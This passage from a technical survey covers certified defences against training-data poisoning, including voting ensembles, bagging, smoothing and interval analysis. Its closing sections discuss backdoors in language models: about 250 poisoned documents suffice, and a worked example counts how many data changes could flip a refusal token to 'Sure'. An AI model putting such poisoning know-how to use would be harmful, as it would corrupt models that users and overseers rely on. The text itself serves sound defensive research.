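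The difficulty depends on the learner and on which changes the attacker may make. If the attacker may insert an example with any features, adding one copy of x with a different label changes the prediction. Flipping the label of the nearest example also changes it. Both cases are trivial to decide because the answer is always "not robust". If the learner chooses the number of neighbours by cross-validation, a simple count is not enough to decide robustness, as explained earlier.

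Missing values can be just as easy to handle. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier that, for each label, multiplies the number of examples with that label by the share of them that match x on each feature, then predicts the label with the highest product. Suppose x is a large file that calls a certain function, and the training set has three missing values, each with two possible values.

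| Label | Files | Large | Size missing | Calls the function | Call data missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Malware | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The product for "harmless" is lowest when its missing value doesn't match x, which gives 7 · 5/7 · 4/7, or about 2.86. The product for "malware" is highest when both of its missing values match, which gives 3 · 2/3 · 3/3 = 2. "Harmless" therefore has the larger product in all eight versions of the training set. The test is exact because each missing value affects only one label's product, so both extremes can occur together. Bian and colleagues show that the test takes no longer than ordinary training and prediction, up to a constant factor.

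Another problem is to find the fewest values an attacker must erase to make a prediction depend on how the missing values are filled in. For a single prediction, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the most damaging change finds this minimum in polynomial time. If a single set of erasures must do this to every prediction on a given list, the problem is NP-complete when the data have at least three features.

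## Can poisoning be bounded without abstracting training sets?

The methods in the earlier sections analyze what an existing learner could do with every allowed training set. One can also build a learner whose structure limits the influence of each training example, so that the proof needs only that limit and not the details of training. Such methods give some of the strongest guarantees against data poisoning, but the guarantees apply to the new learner, and some hold only with high probability or on average.

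### Votes by separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced partition aggregation, which divides the training set into k parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each input by a vote among the models. Inserting or removing an example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

This works only if the part an example goes into depends on that example alone. If the learner assigned examples to parts in turn, removing one could move all the later ones to different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi therefore add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the part number. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always yields the same model.

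Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "harmless". Each change to the training set can move one vote to "malware", which narrows the gap of 40 by 2. After 19 changes, the worst possible result is 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie, so surviving 20 changes depends on how the ensemble breaks ties. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives any ρ insertions or removals with

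2ρ < a − b.

Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. Nine altered examples therefore cannot change the winner of the 70 to 30 vote.

In abstract interpretation terms, this is about the crudest possible treatment of a base model. The analysis treats the model's vote as known if its part of the training data is unchanged, and as arbitrary otherwise. This is pessimistic, because most poisoned examples would not flip a vote, but the analysis's errors can't build up over thousands of training steps.

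The results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) show that the number of models controls a trade-off. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is still 50 percent.

| Data set | Models | Average examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
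| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With k models, a prediction can be guaranteed against at most k/2 changes to the training set, so large guarantees need many models. But each model then has fewer examples to learn from. On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each wrong about half the time still vote correctly on 93 percent of the images. On CIFAR-10, the models become too weak, and a vote of 1,000 models is correct on fewer than half of the images even without an attack.

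The guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 such models was 89 percent accurate, and its certified accuracy was still 50 percent after 392 label flips. On the 13,007 images of ones and sevens, a specialised version classified 95.5 percent of the test images correctly, and none of these predictions could be changed by 5,952 flips, or about 46 percent of the labels.

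*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces a successor, *Finite Aggregation*, in which each example reaches several models. Suppose there are 400 models instead of 100, and each small part of the data goes to four of them. An attacker who alters one part could change four votes out of 400, the same share as before. But if one of those four models already votes for the runner-up, the attacker gains nothing by influencing it, and the winner's lead shrinks by at most 6 votes instead of 8. Finite Aggregation requires training more models, but it raised the share of predictions that were correct and proven robust by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs.

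*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit when its base learner needs as little data as possible, so there may be little room for improvement.

All of these figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new poisoned training set for each test input, though a real attacker has to use the same one for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use integer programming to find how many predictions a single poisoned training set could change at once.

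### Voting on text

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have all the models vote on each token and then continue from the winner. The text is guaranteed to stay the same under only as many changes to the training data as its least robust token can tolerate. If three tokens can tolerate 12, 5 and 9 changes, the whole phrase is guaranteed to stay the same under five.

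Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 100 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request: 50 for "Sorry", 40 for "I" and 10 for "Sure". Five changes could produce a tie between "Sorry" and "I". For "Sure" to win, the attacker must take votes from both of the other tokens and needs 24 changes, which would leave "Sure" with 34 votes and the others with 33 each. "Sorry" is therefore guaranteed to win against up to four changes, while "Sure" is ruled out for up to 23.

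In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling external tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool in 67 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only poisoning of the fine-tuning data, because all 500 models start from the same pretrained network.

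The main drawback is speed. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although they could run in parallel on more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median guarantee fell to 163 changes.

Guarantees for longer free text are weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on human preferences between pairs of answers. With plain voting, they could guarantee that one change to the data would not alter the first token for 86 to 95 percent of prompts, depending on the language model. With nine changes, this fell to between 10 and 46 percent. A run-off between the leading tokens raised those two figures to 42 and 62 percent. Even with the run-off and only one change, the guarantee covered only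 about the first eight tokens on average.

Actual attacks did less damage than these bounds allow. An attack that manipulated 10 percent of the preference data, well beyond what 20 votes can provably withstand, succeeded in up to 48.9 percent of cases against a single model but in 5.7 percent against the corresponding ensemble.

### Random subsamples and random labels

Bagging, a much older ensemble technique, trains each model on a random subsample of the training set. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) showed that this subsampling alone protects against poisoning, because a small subsample probably contains no poisoned examples.

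Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 of 60,000 training examples and each subsample consists of 30 random draws. The chance that a subsample contains none of the altered examples is

(1 − 1,000/60,000)^30 ≈ 0.604.

At most 39.6 percent of the possible subsamples can therefore lead to a different prediction. If 90 percent of them originally led to "harmless" and 10 percent to "malware", the worst possible split is 50.4 to 49.6, and the majority prediction is still "harmless". Jia and colleagues prove that no better limit is possible without assumptions about the base learner.

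The figure of 90 percent can only be estimated, because nobody can train on all 60,000^30 possible sequences of draws. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models on random subsamples and estimate a lower limit for the winner's share and an upper limit for the runner-up's. The probability that all their guarantees for a test set are correct is at least 99.9 percent. With subsamples of 100 examples, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1 percent for 100 poisoned examples.

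Wang and colleagues point out that the 0.1 percent chance of error applies to a test set of fixed size, so the total risk grows as a deployed system answers more queries. They also compare published results on CIFAR-10. With ten poisoned examples, partition aggregation proved, with no chance of error, that more than 46 percent of test predictions were correct and robust, while bagging proved this for less than 40 percent. The comparison applies best to insertions, because the analysis of bagging counts an altered example once and the analysis of partition aggregation counts it twice.

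Randomised smoothing adds noise to the data instead of selecting from it. Researchers first used it for test-time robustness, by classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) applies the noise to the training labels. For an input x, the smoothed learner returns the label that a model would be most likely to predict if each training label were flipped with probability q before training.

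If an attacker flips a few labels beforehand, the random flips largely hide the difference. Let p be the probability of the most likely label. With two classes, the prediction survives r flips if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 0.99 and q = 0.4, the right-hand side is about 19.9, so up to 19 flips cannot change the prediction. With q = 0.1 and the same p, it is about 0.9, so the bound does not cover even one flip. More noise hides more of the attack, but it makes learning harder and tends to lower p.

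For most learners, estimating p would require training many models, and the guarantee would again be probabilistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear least squares, where the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the labels. They can then bound p with a formula, so their guarantee is certain, and the method takes little more computation than ordinary classification. At telling ones from sevens, the smoothed classifier was 94.5 percent accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1 percent for an undefended one.

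### Guarantees about averages

If a learner satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of resulting models by at most e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply this limit once for each of k changes. Suppose a cost of zero or more measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Then

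expected cost after the attack ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost before it.

With ε = 0.1, an attacker has to change at least seven examples to halve the expected cost. This bound has the same form as PrivaTree's accuracy guarantee and likewise holds only on average.

The bound also weakens quickly as the number of changes grows. With ε = 0.3 and 50 changes, the factor is e^(−15), or about 0.0000003. Jia and colleagues used this value of ε on the images of ones and sevens, and the privacy-based certified accuracy for 50 poisoned examples was 0, compared with 96.95 percent for bagging. Smoothing over both features and labels also had a certified accuracy of 0, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because its guarantee counts individual changed values. Each image has 784 pixels and a label, so a guarantee against 50 altered images must cover 39,250 changed values. In experiments by Ma and colleagues,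 attacks on differentially private learners did less harm than the bound permits.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an earlier guarantee about average performance on new data. It assumes that the learner trains only on examples within a set of plausible ones, and derives an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attacker who adds examples can cause. As Levine and Feizi explain, this result assumes that the test data resemble the clean training data, and it guarantees nothing about any individual input.

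Whether Antidote was the first verifier for data poisoning therefore depends on the definition. Steinhardt and colleagues had bounded the overall damage two years earlier, but Drews and colleagues used Antidote to prove that particular predictions by a particular learner would not change, which is training-time robustness as defined here. Rosenfeld and colleagues later described their method as the first to give guarantees for individual predictions against any type of poisoning, although Antidote had already done so for decision trees.

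### Replacing the network with a kernel model

Another way to avoid analysing thousands of training steps is to study a model whose training has a simple mathematical description. A support vector machine classifies x by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. Training it means solving one convex optimisation problem. A kernel called the neural tangent kernel describes how a very wide neural network changes during training. With a suitable loss function, training such a network is equivalent to training a support vector machine with this kernel.

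Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) use this equivalence in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Poisoning is a two-level problem, since the attacker first chooses a training set and the learner then finds the best model for it. For a support vector machine, constraints can express the conditions for the best model, so they turn both levels into a single mixed-integer linear program that a standard solver can handle. They apply the method to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and allow the attacker to change the nodes' features.

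The approach leaves the training procedure unchanged but idealises the network. Sosnin and colleagues note that its guarantees are certain to hold only for infinitely wide networks, and that it covers fewer kinds of attack than Abstract Gradient Training. The method also works with other kernels, so there is no gap between the idealised model and the real one when the real one is a support vector machine.

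### Altered inputs as well

Researchers disagree about whether voting protects against backdoor attacks, which combine poisoned training data with a trigger in the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that it does, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoning. Sosnin and colleagues write that partitioning methods cannot handle backdoors. The two statements refer to different guarantees. For an input x′ that contains the trigger, the vote can prove

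L(T′)(x′) = L(T)(x′),

so poisoning within the budget has no effect on the prediction for x′. But the trigger might fool even an ensemble trained on clean data, and to rule this out one must also compare x′ with the original input x.

PECAN, a deterministic defence against backdoors, combines partition aggregation with test-time verification. Suppose 70 of 100 models vote "harmless", and the verifier proves that 60 of those 70 would vote the same way under every allowed change to the input x. PECAN counts the other 40 models as votes for "malware", which leaves a margin of 20. The prediction therefore survives nine insertions or removals of training examples together with any allowed change to x.

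Other ensembles give probabilistic joint guarantees. RAB applies randomised smoothing to the whole training set and the input. It limits the total change across all the training images, and according to Levine and Feizi, the largest guarantee it reported for the digits one and seven amounted to two pixels across all 13,007 images. BagFlip combines bagging with random changes to the data and assumes a limit on how many features the attacker may change. Lorenz and colleagues list it as suitable for categorical but not real-valued features.

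### A new learner or the one in use?

In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with two of these alternatives on MNIST with flipped labels. It gave higher certified accuracy than randomised smoothing only for small numbers of flips, and it never beat partition aggregation, which used 3,000 models.

The methods were not compared under quite the same conditions. Sosnin and colleagues took the other methods' results from the original papers, and the curve for partition aggregation comes from the version for label flips, which uses a neural network to learn features from all the images. Abstract Gradient Training received 32 features from principal component analysis, a simpler, linear way of compressing data. Better features might have narrowed the gap, but Abstract Gradient Training's bounds would still have widened during training, whereas the ensemble's margin depends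 only on a count of votes.

The ensemble adds computation mainly at prediction time, since every query has to go through 3,000 models. Training adds less because each model sees so little data. Going by the times Levine and Feizi report, training all 3,000 would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to learn the shared features, and many could train in parallel. The more serious limitation is that if a task needs most of the training set to produce one good model, dividing the set among hundreds of models will ruin the accuracy, as on CIFAR-10 when labels and images could both change.

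Voting is usually the better option for someone who expects poisoning, can choose the learner and has enough data. But its guarantee does not help a hospital that already uses a single, ordinarily trained network and wants to know how much mislabelled scans could have affected a diagnosis. Antidote, FullCert and Abstract Gradient Training address that question, although Abstract Gradient Training covers inserted examples only if training uses gradient clipping.

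The two approaches could also work together, as Sosnin and colleagues suggested in 2025. Partition aggregation assumes that one poisoned example can flip a model's vote. Suppose an analysis of training proved that each of the 70 models voting "harmless" would keep its vote after any two changes to its part of the data. Flipping one of these votes would then take at least three changes. An attacker who needs to flip 20 votes for a tie would have to make at least 60 changes, so the prediction would survive 59 changes instead of 19.

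## Which work proves which kind of robustness, and at what scale?

The methods in the last section change the learner to limit the effect of poisoned data. Research on test-time robustness also uses special learners to obtain guarantees, under the name "certified training". That name makes the two fields easy to confuse.

### Certified training

Certified training usually means training a neural network so that a verifier can later prove its predictions robust to changed inputs. This training gives no guarantee against poisoned data. The idea goes back to two papers from 2018, *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, and *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues.

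Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each training image. Certified training puts a box of allowed changes around the image, passes the box through the layers with interval analysis, and calculates the highest loss that the resulting score ranges permit. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

The small network from the second section shows the effect. Its output was −x5 + x6, and interval analysis gave [−4, 2], which was too wide to prove that the score stays below the "malware" threshold of 1.5. Suppose training lowers the weight of x6 from 1 to 0.5. The interval shrinks to [−4, 1] and the proof succeeds, even though interval analysis is no more precise than before. The score at the centre of the box is still −2.

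Like certified training, FullCert puts boxes around training images and runs interval analysis during training. In certified training, the boxes represent inputs that the finished model may receive, whereas in FullCert they represent other versions of the training set. Each step of certified training gives every weight a single new value, while each step of FullCert gives every weight an interval. Certified training therefore produces one model from one training set. If an attacker has mislabelled part of that set, the model may provably give the same wrong answer for every input in a box.

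In the FullCert paper, Lorenz and colleagues warn that the term "certified training" may cause confusion with their method. But their next paper, whose title begins *MIBP-Cert: Certified Training against Data Perturbations*, uses the term for proofs about changed training data.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared the leading methods of certified training, in the usual sense, in *CTBENCH*. They tuned each method carefully and checked all the networks with the same verifier. The table gives the best certified accuracy they reached on each task. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

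| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Certified training greatly reduces ordinary accuracy on photographs, but without it the verifier could prove almost nothing. Mao and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which searches for a harmful alteration of each training image and trains on the altered image. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, a network trained this way withstood strong attacks on 93.8 percent of the test images. But the verifier could not prove any of the first ten predictions robust, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

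Plain intervals have generally worked better in training than zonotopes or linear bounds, even though those are tighter. Mao and colleagues cite work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss less smooth and so harder to reduce. The strongest recent methods use a loss that is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss on the worst input an attack finds, which may be too low, and the interval loss, which may be too high. The proofs remain sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

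When Mao and colleagues carefully tuned all the methods, the best published lead over plain interval training also shrank. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, it fell from 0.5 to 0.15 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, it fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points, which is still substantial.

### Reading a guarantee

To find out what a paper proves, it helps to ask five questions:

- What may change?
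- Is the learner the one people already use, or a new one?
- Is the guarantee certain, or does it hold only with high probability or on average?
- Does the budget apply to each batch or to the whole training set?
- May the input change too?

The table answers them for the main methods.

| Method | What may change | Learner | Guarantee | Budget applies to | Input too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2, DeepPoly, CROWN, Beta-CROWN, silva | The input | Any that yields a suitable model | Certain | No training budget | Only the input |
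| Certified training | The input | New | Certain after a verifier's proof | No training budget | Only the input |
| Antidote | Examples removed | Original | Certain | Whole set | No |
| Antidote-P | Records missing, mislabelled or fake | Original | Certain | Whole set | No |
| Nearest neighbours, by Li and colleagues | Examples removed | Original | Certain | Whole set | No |
| Exact linear regression | Labels wrong | Original | Certain | Whole set | No |
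| ZORRO | Features and labels uncertain | Original | Certain | No limit on number | No |
| FullCert | All features, slightly | Original | Certain | No limit on number | Yes |
| MIBP-Cert | Whatever its constraints can express | Original | Certain | Whole set, if it is one batch | No |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Examples altered, removed or replaced | Original, with clipping for replacement | Certain | Each batch | Yes |
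| Partition aggregation | Examples inserted or removed, or labels flipped | New | Certain | Whole set | No |
| PECAN | Examples inserted or removed | New | Certain | Whole set | Yes |
| Bagging | Examples altered, inserted or removed | New | High probability | Whole set | No |
| BagFlip | Some features and labels | New | High probability | Whole set | Yes |
| Smoothed labels, by Rosenfeld and colleagues | Labels flipped | New | Certain for least squares | Whole set | No |
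| PrivaTree | Examples added or removed | New | On average | Whole set | No |

Certified accuracies are comparable only if the methods allow the same changes. FullCert allows small changes to every feature, while BagFlip allows any change to a few features. When Lorenz and colleagues compared the two, each worked only for its own kind of change. BagFlip also trains 1,000 models and uses their vote in place of the original learner's predictions, whereas FullCert assesses the predictions of a single, normally trained model.

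In the MIBP-Cert paper, Lorenz and colleagues divide the field into probabilistic methods based on ensembles and deterministic methods based on bounds. Partition aggregation fits neither group because it uses an ensemble but its guarantee has no chance of error. The paper mentions it as a deterministic form of bagging.

The same paper is also too strict about the budget in Abstract Gradient Training. It says the method handles a limit on the total number of altered examples only when the whole training set forms a single batch, but a budget of n for every batch also covers n alterations anywhere in the set.

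Claims to be first also depend on these distinctions. Lorenz and colleagues describe FullCert as the first work to bring certification based on bounds to training. That claim can hold only for neural networks, because Drews and colleagues had already used intervals to verify decision-tree learning in 2019. Even for neural networks, Sosnin and colleagues present their own preliminary work as earlier than FullCert.

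### How far test-time verification reaches

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN and Beta-CROWN. In the main track, it solved 2,575 of about 2,700 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results, including two from an additional track (VGGNet16 and the vision transformers).

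| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

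The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allowed every pixel to change by up to 1/255, and the designers had removed any that a simple method could prove or an attack could refute. Transformers also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than networks with only ReLUs, and each kind needs its own bounds.

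Transformers may already have become easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports more than a dozen transformer problems that one entrant solved in about a second each and no other entrant solved.

The 2025 contest also showed how rounding can undermine a proof. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by no more than a millionth. The looser rule raised the number of wrong or unsupported answers in the main track from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 5 to 17 for a tool called NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for another called NNV. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

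### How far training-time verification reaches

Verification can handle large training sets when the learner only counts or compares. Antidote handled 13,007 images, and the nearest-neighbour method of Li and colleagues handled 60,000. For neural networks trained in the ordinary way, the size of the network and the length of training limit verification more than the amount of data does.

The largest training set for Abstract Gradient Training was the electricity data, with about two million records, but the network had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues still obtained a useful limit on the network's error when the attacker could slightly alter every record. MIBP-Cert has tighter bounds, but its experiments used two-layer networks and at most a few hundred training examples.

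The most ambitious experiment with Abstract Gradient Training uses a network that steers a car. The network has convolutional layers with 24 to 64 filters, followed by dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it on five videos from a public driving data set. They then fine-tuned only the dense layers on another video with difficult lighting, and assumed that an attacker could alter some of that video's steering angles. Fine-tuning made the steering more accurate on the new video. The guarantee weakened as the number of altered angles grew, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each angle could move. The guarantee does not cover poisoning of the first five videos.

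Certified training can make up for imprecise analysis of test-time robustness by finding a network that suits the analysis. Analyses of training have no such remedy yet because, as Lorenz and colleagues explain, training cannot correct the errors these analyses accumulate. Their FullCert paper suggests looking for learners less sensitive to changes in their data, which might allow tighter guarantees.

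Ensembles don't analyse the training steps, so they reach much larger models, such as the billion-parameter language models that Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned.

### Poisoned language models

Pretraining is a realistic target for poisoning because language models learn from huge numbers of documents that nobody has checked individually. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controls a certain percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, attacks would become harder as training sets grow.

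Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest training set was 43 times as big as the smallest, so a poisoned share about 43 times smaller was enough. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

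A guarantee against a poisoned fraction such as 0.1 percent would therefore be hard to interpret without the size of the training set, because the important question is whether it covers a few hundred documents.

More precise verification alone could not provide such a guarantee, because a successful backdoor is a counterexample to training-time robustness. If x contains the trigger, and T′ is the training set T with the poisoned documents added, then the learner L produces different predictions L(T)(x) and L(T′)(x). No sound verifier can prove this prediction robust for that learner and budget. Predictions for inputs without the trigger may still be robust, but protecting predictions for inputs with it requires a different learner or a way to keep the poisoned documents out of the training set.

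By the formula for partition aggregation, voting would need more than 500 models to withstand 250 inserted documents, even if all the models agreed. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 0.5 billion, less than a tenth of the training data used for the smallest model in the study by Souly and colleagues. Each model would probably be much weaker than one trained on all the data, and all 501 would have to process every query.

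No certificate yet covers the pretraining of a language model. Methods that keep the original learner have not certified the training of a whole transformer of any practical size, and voting ensembles for text protect only fine-tuning. The analyses of neural network training also don't cover decisions developers make after looking at the data. If poisoned data led them to choose a different learning rate, for example, the guarantee would no longer apply.
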